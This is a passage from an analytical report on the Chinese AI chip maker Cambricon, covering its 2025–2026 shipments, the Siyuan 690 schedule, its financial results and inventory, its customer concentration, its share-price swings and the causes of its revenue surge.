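In the last stage, packaging, a company mounts the processor and its HBM on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine connections. A failed package can waste good dies and scarce memory. Tom's Hardware writes that China has no equivalent of TSMC's most advanced packaging lines, but in August 2026 TrendForce's *China’s AI Chip Makers Make Waves* described Chinese advanced packaging as maturing. None of these sources gives a packaging capacity for Cambricon, so how close the company is to its packaging limit is unknown.

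### What Cambricon shipped in 2025

Cambricon's annual report gives the firmest numbers. The company made 127,673 chips and boards in 2025, about five times as many as in 2024, and sold 117,436. These figures include products other than the 590, and a board can carry more than one chip, so they don't show how many 590s Cambricon made.

Outside estimates were fairly close to Cambricon's own figures. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of 142,000 units for the year, about 11% more than Cambricon made. The market researcher IDC put shipments at 116,000, within about 1% of the company's sales figure. The 500,000 target, which the press described as more than a tripling, was nearly four times actual production.

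Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, according to IDC figures that Peddie cites from Reuters. Huawei supplied about 812,000 of them, seven times as many as Cambricon, which supplied 7%. *Inside Cambricon’s AI workload Test* (Liao, 2026) places Cambricon roughly level with Baidu's Kunlunxin and behind Alibaba's T-Head.

Cambricon's annual report lists 857,057 chips and boards in stock, more than seven years of sales at the 2025 rate. This count could mislead, because most of the stock must be far cheaper than a 590 and probably consists of old edge chips. At the average cost of the products Cambricon sold in 2025, the stock would be worth about 21 billion yuan, but the company's entire inventory, including raw materials, was valued at 4.9 billion.

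### The Siyuan 690's schedule

Cambricon has announced no launch date for the 690. TrendForce's *China GPU Race Intensifies* cites a report from the Chinese technology site Leiphone that mass production was due to begin by the end of 2025. After supply disruptions late that year, the rumoured date moved to the second half of 2026, with only limited volume. TrendForce's own December 2025 analysis described the chip as still in testing and mentioned the same possible delay.

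Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the brokerage Huatai Securities were more confident. On 8 February 2026 they wrote in *新品进展顺利，上调 27 年预测* that Cambricon's next-generation product was progressing well and that the company still led in securing supply. They did not name the 690 or give a production date. They based the supply claim on a rise in inventory and in prepayments to suppliers, which shows that Cambricon was buying materials but is weak evidence that a new chip worked. They also expected production capacity to grow faster in 2027, so their optimism is compatible with a late 690.

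Liao contradicts the reported delay, writing in July 2026 that the 690 had reached large-scale production early in the year. He attributes this to "public information" without identifying it. He describes a chip with two dies made on N+2, 196 GB of HBM3, a price of about 135,000 yuan and an FP16 speed above 700 TFLOPS, which would be about 71% of an H100's. HBM3 normally comes in 16 GB or 24 GB stacks, and 196 is not a multiple of either, so he may have meant 192 GB, which is eight 24 GB stacks. A chip with that much memory would make the HBM shortage worse.

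Peddie's November 2026 article is more consistent with the delay. He writes that analysts expected testing of a new chip to support fourth-quarter sales and saw HBM supply and cost as obstacles to bringing new chips to market. He doesn't name the 690 either, but if it had been in large-scale production since early 2026, analysts probably wouldn't still be discussing tests. The 690 is most likely in testing or limited production in late 2026, and no public evidence confirms large shipments.

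### Is 500,000 within reach?

Cambricon's growth probably depends more on supply than on demand. TrendForce relays a report that ByteDance, said to be Cambricon's largest customer, had pre-ordered 200,000 chips, far more than Cambricon sold to all customers in 2025. *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026) also identifies supply capacity as the key to the company's growth.

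Cambricon has not published unit sales for 2026, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Peddie reports revenue of 9.53 billion yuan for the first nine months. At 2025's average of 55,000 yuan a unit, that is about 173,000 units. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be around 237,000, twice the 2025 total and less than half the target.

To sell 500,000 cards in 2026 at the 2025 average price, Cambricon would need about 18 billion yuan of revenue in the fourth quarter, five times the third quarter's. Selling more cheap cards could raise the count, but if fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, the average price would have to fall to about 26,000 yuan to reach 500,000. Large sales of the 690 at 135,000 yuan each would mean fewer cards for the same revenue. Liao reports a market rumour of a lower 2026 figure, 300,000 cards, but even that would require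 fourth-quarter revenue to be double the third quarter's at the 2025 average price.

Cambricon will therefore almost certainly miss the 500,000 target, probably by a wide margin. Low yield, a small share of SMIC's wafers or a lack of HBM could each explain the shortfall, but the wafer and memory estimates make HBM the most likely cause.

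## What the accounts and share price show

Cambricon's revenue grew ninefold between 2023 and 2025, and the company sold more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The table gives its results in billions of yuan. The full-year figures come from Cambricon's 2025 annual report, and the 2026 revenue and profit come from Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). An empty cell means the sources give no figure.

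| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.71 | 1.17 | 6.50 | 9.53 |
| Net profit | −0.85 | −0.45 | 2.06 | 3.72 |
| Net profit without one-off items | −1.04 | −0.86 | 1.77 | |
| Operating cash flow | −0.60 | −1.62 | −0.50 | |
| Inventory at end of period | | 1.77 | 4.94 | 11.66 |

### From losses to profit

Cambricon had its first profitable quarter at the end of 2024. Li counted seven profitable quarters in a row by June 2026, and the next quarter was the most profitable yet. In March 2026, Cambricon's share name lost the "U" that marks unprofitable companies on the STAR Market (Chen Shiyi, 2026, *寒武纪2025年净利20.59亿元首度扭亏*).

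Cambricon's revenue rose 4,348% in the first half of 2025, to 2.88 billion yuan from about 65 million a year earlier. This is the most quoted growth figure, and it is correct, but the starting point was low because Cambricon made almost all of its 2024 revenue, about 1.11 billion yuan, in the second half of that year. Compared with those six months, revenue in the first half of 2025 was up about 160%, which is still very fast growth.

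Cambricon became profitable by selling much more while its other costs barely rose. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods sold, rose by 2.92 billion yuan in 2025, while spending on research, sales and administration rose by only about 150 million. Its gross margin, the share of revenue kept as gross profit, fell slightly to 55%.

One-off items, mostly government subsidies, added only 289 million yuan to Cambricon's 2025 profit. Without them, the company would still have earned 1.77 billion yuan. It also recorded almost no income tax, probably because of its past losses. Its profit margin will be lower once it pays tax at a normal rate.

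Growth since then has been uneven, as the next table shows, also in billions of yuan. The 2025 figures come from the annual report, those for the first quarter of 2026 from National Business Daily's *见证历史！寒武纪大涨，市值突破1万亿元创纪录* (2026), and those for the third quarter from Yicai Global. The second-quarter figures are the nine-month total minus the first and third quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue | Change on previous quarter | Net profit | Operating cash flow |
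|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1.11 | | 0.36 | −1.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.77 | +59% | 0.68 | 2.31 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.73 | −2% | 0.57 | −0.94 |
| Q4 2025 | 1.89 | +9% | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.89 | +53% | 1.01 | |
| Q2 2026 | 3.11 | +8% | 1.30 | |
| Q3 2026 | 3.53 | +14% | 1.40 | −0.08 |

China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (August 2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described a "sharp cooldown" because year-on-year growth had fallen from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second. It rose to 104% in the third quarter. Most of this swing comes from differences between the 2025 quarters used for comparison. Quarter on quarter, Cambricon grew sharply in the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and slowly or not at all in between. That pattern would fit a company whose sales depend on when new supply arrives, but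 large customers ordering in batches would also produce it.

### Why profit hasn't become cash

Cambricon reported a profit of 2.06 billion yuan in 2025, but its operations used 498 million yuan in cash, mainly because its inventory grew. A company that buys wafers or memory spends the cash at once but records the cost only when it sells the finished product. Cambricon's inventory grew by 3.17 billion yuan during the year, more than its profit.

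Inventory then more than doubled, to 11.66 billion yuan at the end of September 2026. If the gross margin stayed near 55%, the goods Cambricon sold in the third quarter cost it about 1.6 billion yuan, so it held enough stock for almost two years of sales at that pace. Its total liabilities rose 56% in the same quarter, to 7.24 billion yuan, so suppliers or lenders are probably financing part of the stock.

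Cambricon may be preparing for growth. It says the 2025 increase in inventory was mainly raw materials, and that it builds up strategic stocks because materials are getting more expensive. A company on the Entity List also has good reason to buy scarce parts whenever it can. At a 55% gross margin, 11.66 billion yuan of inventory could support about 26 billion yuan of sales, twice what Cambricon is likely to sell in 2026.

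The other reading is that some of the inventory will never sell at full price. Cambricon lists this among its risks, and *Cambricon verdient 148 Prozent mehr* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the company is already writing down inventory, which means lowering its recorded value and taking the difference as a loss. Dies made for the 590 could lose value quickly once the 690 or a better rival is on sale, though memory is easier to reuse. Losing about a third of the inventory's value would wipe out the profit from the first nine months of 2026.

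Raw materials account for most of the rise in inventory in 2025, but it is unclear how much of the 2026 increase is unsold chips. A company short of every input couldn't have accumulated this much inventory, so Cambricon more likely has plenty of some parts while it waits for others, or for packaging.

Cambricon was in no danger of running out of money at the end of 2025. It held 1.3 billion yuan in cash and 4.3 billion in short-term financial products, much of it from a share sale that October.

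### Who is buying

The annual report gives the customers' shares of sales but not their names. The top five accounted for 92.36% of revenue in 2023, 94.63% in 2024 and 88.66% in 2025. The "94%" in press reports is therefore the 2024 figure for the top five customers combined.

Reports that a single customer accounts for roughly 80% of Cambricon's sales most likely refer to 2024. The largest customer in 2025 accounted for 26%, buying 1.70 billion yuan of products. The reports can't refer to just the first half of 2025 either, because 80% of revenue in those six months would be 2.30 billion yuan, more than any customer spent in the full year.

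| Customer in 2025 | Purchases (billion yuan) | Share of revenue | Listed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.70 | 26% | New |
| Second | 1.40 | 22% | New |
| Third | 1.24 | 19% | Long-term partner |
| Fourth | 0.76 | 12% | New |
| Fifth | 0.65 | 10% | New |

Four of the five were new in 2025, and their purchases equal 85% of that year's revenue growth. Cambricon still depends on a few buyers, but much less on any single one. The turnover among them is also a risk, since the new customers could leave just as quickly.

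According to press reports, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is the largest buyer, with the 200,000-chip pre-order mentioned earlier, and Alibaba is expected to follow. The accounts neither confirm nor rule this out. If ByteDance was the largest customer in 2025, it received only about 31,000 chips, assuming it paid the average price. The full pre-order would be worth about 11 billion yuan at that price, more than Cambricon's revenue from all customers in the first nine months of 2026. If the order is real, either ByteDance is paying much less per chip or Cambricon still has a large part of the order to deliver.

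Cambricon also lists its largest customer of 2025 as new, so whoever bought most of its products in 2024 wasn't the largest buyer a year later. This is a problem for the idea that ByteDance dominated sales in both years. The filing could be misleading, however, because Cambricon sells to server makers. An internet company that buys servers with Cambricon chips from two manufacturers could appear as two customers, or not at all.

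Alibaba is an uncertain customer because its own chip designer, T-Head, competes with Cambricon. Morningstar's *Cambricon Technologies Corp Ltd Class A Analysis* (3 December 2026) forecasts that Huawei and the internet companies' in-house chips will take business from Cambricon later in the decade. *科创板首只万亿元市值个股诞生* (Ke Yang, 2026) reports that Chen Tianshi responded to this concern in April 2026 by saying that internet companies design chips mainly around their own businesses, while Cambricon's are general-purpose and suit many industries. His argument is reasonable for hospitals and banks, but less reassuring for an internet company that is itself one of the big buyers.

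### A share price that is easy to misread

On 28 August 2025 Cambricon's shares reached 1,595.88 yuan, overtaking the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai's as the most expensive in mainland China. This was mostly symbolic, because Moutai had about three times as many shares and was still far larger by market value. Goldman Sachs had set a target price of 1,835 yuan that month. Cambricon warned investors that its share price might have moved away from the company's fundamentals, and forecast revenue of 5–7 billion yuan for the year. Actual revenue fell within that range.

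In October 2025 Cambricon sold 3.33 million new shares at 1,195.02 yuan each. It raised 3.99 billion yuan, mainly to develop chips and software for large AI models.

In May 2026 Cambricon gave shareholders 4.9 extra shares for every ten they held. This bonus issue split the same company into more shares, so earlier prices must be divided by 1.49 to be comparable with later ones. After that adjustment, the August 2025 high is 1,071 yuan, Goldman's target is 1,232 yuan and the price of the share sale is 802 yuan. Market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, doesn't need this adjustment.

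The table also gives the trailing price-to-earnings ratio, which is market value divided by the profit of the latest four reported quarters.

| Date | Share price (yuan) | Market value (billion yuan) | Trailing price-to-earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 (high) | 1,595.88 | 668 | about 600 |
| 12 March 2026 | 1,099 | 463 | 225 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1,595.55 | 1,002 | 369 |
| 26 October 2026 | 968 | 608 | 146 |
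| 27 November 2026 (afternoon) | 1,093.91 | 687 | 165 |

The August 2025 price was not the peak. On 30 June 2026 the shares closed within a yuan of that price, but the company was worth about 50% more than in August 2025, at just over a trillion yuan.

By 26 October it had lost about 40% of that value, even though it had just announced record results. Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, links the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares and growing doubts about the returns on AI investment. Market value dropped below 500 billion yuan on 3 November, according to East Money's *寒武纪跌超8% 市值跌破五千亿* (2026). That is about 796 yuan a share, slightly less than the adjusted price investors paid in the October 2025 sale.

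The shares then recovered, closing at 970 yuan on 24 November (East Money, *寒武纪今日大宗交易折价成交10.93万股 成交额8492.61万元*, 2026). Three days later, they were up 16% on the day at the afternoon price given in Zheng's *寒武纪股价重回1000元以上* (2026). Trading was still heavy in December. JRJ's *12月4日12股成交额超过百亿* (2026) lists Cambricon among twelve mainland shares with turnover above 10 billion yuan on 4 December, but not among those that moved by 5% or more.

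Between August 2025 and October 2026, Cambricon's market value fell by 9% while its profit almost quadrupled, so its price-to-earnings ratio fell by three-quarters, to 165. That is still extremely high, and makes sense only if profits keep growing very quickly.

Cambricon has set a performance target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue over 2026–2028, Yicai Global reports. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, revenue for the year will be about 13 billion, leaving 87 billion for the next two. Growing at a steady rate, revenue would have to more than double each year, to roughly 28 billion in 2027 and 59 billion in 2028. At the profit margin of early 2026, the 2028 revenue would produce a profit of about 23 billion yuan. The November market value is 30 times that profit.

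Morningstar's forecast is lower, with revenue growing by an average of 89% a year to 2028, which would give about 79 billion yuan over the three years. It still expects Cambricon's share of the Chinese market to rise from 7% in 2025 to a peak of 17% by 2027, but it is less optimistic about the years after that and calls the shares of Chinese AI chip designers "grossly overvalued". Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, also told Ke in June that Cambricon's valuation was on the high side, and pointed to its dependence on big customers.

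### What caused the surge

The timing of Cambricon's growth suggests that US export controls, the popular explanation, were not the only cause. Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, yet in 2023 Cambricon had revenue of 709 million yuan and lost more than that. When sales rose sharply in late 2024, Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20 legally. Cambricon had revenue of 1.11 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, before the US government required a licence for the H20 in April.

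The controls also hurt Cambricon at first, because the Entity List cut it off from TSMC. It couldn't gain much from Nvidia's absence until it had something to sell. TrendForce estimates that volume production of the 590 began in the third quarter of 2024, one quarter before Cambricon's first profit. The new chip and a factory able to make it are therefore a good explanation for when the surge began.

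The accounts offer some support for this. Cambricon sold about three times as many chips and boards in 2025 as in 2024, and its average revenue per unit rose by 83%, from about 30,000 to 55,000 yuan. Its average cost per unit rose by 90%, which charging more for the same products would not explain, so Cambricon was probably selling a larger share of expensive, more capable products. More expensive memory, or more sales of complete servers, could account for part of the increase.

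But a chip can be better than Cambricon's old ones without being better than Nvidia's, and the company's rivals also grew. Ge reports strong growth in revenue and profit at Hygon, another Chinese chip designer. When several suppliers do well at once, a shared cause is more likely, such as rising demand for AI computing or the lack of foreign chips. Cambricon attributes its growth to rising demand for AI computing and the competitiveness of its own products, and does not mention export controls.

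Rising demand was surely necessary for Cambricon's growth, but it doesn't explain why customers chose its chips. Chinese internet companies had wanted Nvidia chips for years, and many would presumably have spent the extra money on those if they could have bought them freely. Chinese purchasing policy, like the US controls, steered buyers away from Nvidia. In September 2024, just before Cambricon's sales surged, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20. This pressure may have helped start the surge, and the stronger instructions reported a year later may well have helped sustain it. Cambricon lists telecom operators and finance, where state-owned companies are prominent, among the industries that deployed its products on a large scale in 2025, but it doesn't say how much each bought.

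In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, more than four times Cambricon's revenue in a largely overlapping period. Cambricon still had its best quarter ever, so demand may be large enough for both companies, at least while Cambricon can't make many more chips. This is the best evidence so far, but it is weak, because Cambricon's customers had probably placed their orders months earlier and Beijing was keeping many of the Nvidia chips out of the mainland.

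Investors believe the controls matter. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) describes a jump in shares across the AI chip supply chain at the end of November, after the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips. But the article doesn't name Cambricon, and the brokerage it cites expects AI developers to turn to Huawei and Alibaba.

The most plausible explanation is that the 590's arrival and rising AI demand did most to start the surge, while export controls and Beijing's policy made it much larger. The accounts can't show how much larger, because they don't separate the 590 from other cloud products, state-owned buyers from private ones, or customers who preferred a Siyuan chip from those who couldn't get an Nvidia one.
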